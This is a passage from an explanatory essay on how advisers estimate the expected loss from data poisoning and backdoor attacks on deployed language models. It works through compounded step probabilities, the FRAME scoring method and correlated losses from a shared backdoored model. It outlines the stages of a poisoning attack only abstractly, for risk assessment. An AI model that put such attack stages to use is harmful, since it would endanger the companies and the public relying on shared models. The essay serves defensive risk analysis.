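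A better forecast would name an event that outsiders could recognise, such as at least two companies publicly confirming by the end of 2028 that poisoned data changed the behaviour of a language model they had deployed. This would test only part of the disagreement, because someone who thinks poisoning is common but well hidden could reasonably bet against it.

### How small differences become large ones

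Two reasonable people can reach very different estimates of expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its cost. Suppose two advisers assess the same company. One thinks there is a 0.1% chance each year of a successful poisoning attack that would cost $1 million, for an expected loss of $1,000 a year. The other thinks there is a 5% chance of an attack that would cost $50 million, for an expected loss of $2.5 million a year.

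These numbers are invented, but fairly ordinary disagreements could produce the gap in probability. For an attack to succeed, the attacker has to prefer poisoning to a cheaper method, get examples into the data, have enough of them, keep their effect through later training, and escape notice. An adviser who gives each of these five steps a 25% chance arrives at

0.25^5 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%,

while one who gives each a 55% chance arrives at

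0.55^5 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

Multiplying the chances of the five steps is valid only if each chance is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. An attacker skilled enough to manage one step is probably more likely to manage the next, so multiplying five separate guesses can give a result that is much too low.

| Chance of a successful attack each year | Expected loss if it costs $1 million | Expected loss if it costs $50 million |
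|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $2.5 million |

Disagreements about probability and severity each change the expected loss by a factor of 50. People can also agree on an expected loss of $50,000 when some fear a rare disaster and others expect frequent small losses. The first group has more reason to restrict what the model can do, while the second has more reason to pay for checking the data. A defence that cost $100,000 a year and halved the probability of an attack would pay for itself only if the high estimates of both probability and severity were correct.

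In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) try to replace such guesses with a systematic score. A system's owner fills in a questionnaire about how easily a particular kind of attacker could reach the system and how much damage different failures would do. *FRAME* combines the answers with success rates from published experiments and ranks the possible attacks. They tried it on six systems and report that experts largely agreed with the results. But agreement with experts is weak evidence when experts disagree with one another about poisoning. The published success rates may also come from experiments that favoured the attacker or averaged over very different targets.

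Expected loss also doesn't measure whether many companies would be hit at once, which matters to governments. Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the attacks are unrelated, about one company a year will suffer the loss. If all the companies use the same model and one backdoor would hit them together, they will lose $1 billion at once every 1,000 years, on average, and nothing in other years. Each company's expected loss is $1,000 a year in both cases, so a company that considers only its own losses has no reason to treat them differently, but a government has to plan for all 1,000 being hit in the same week.
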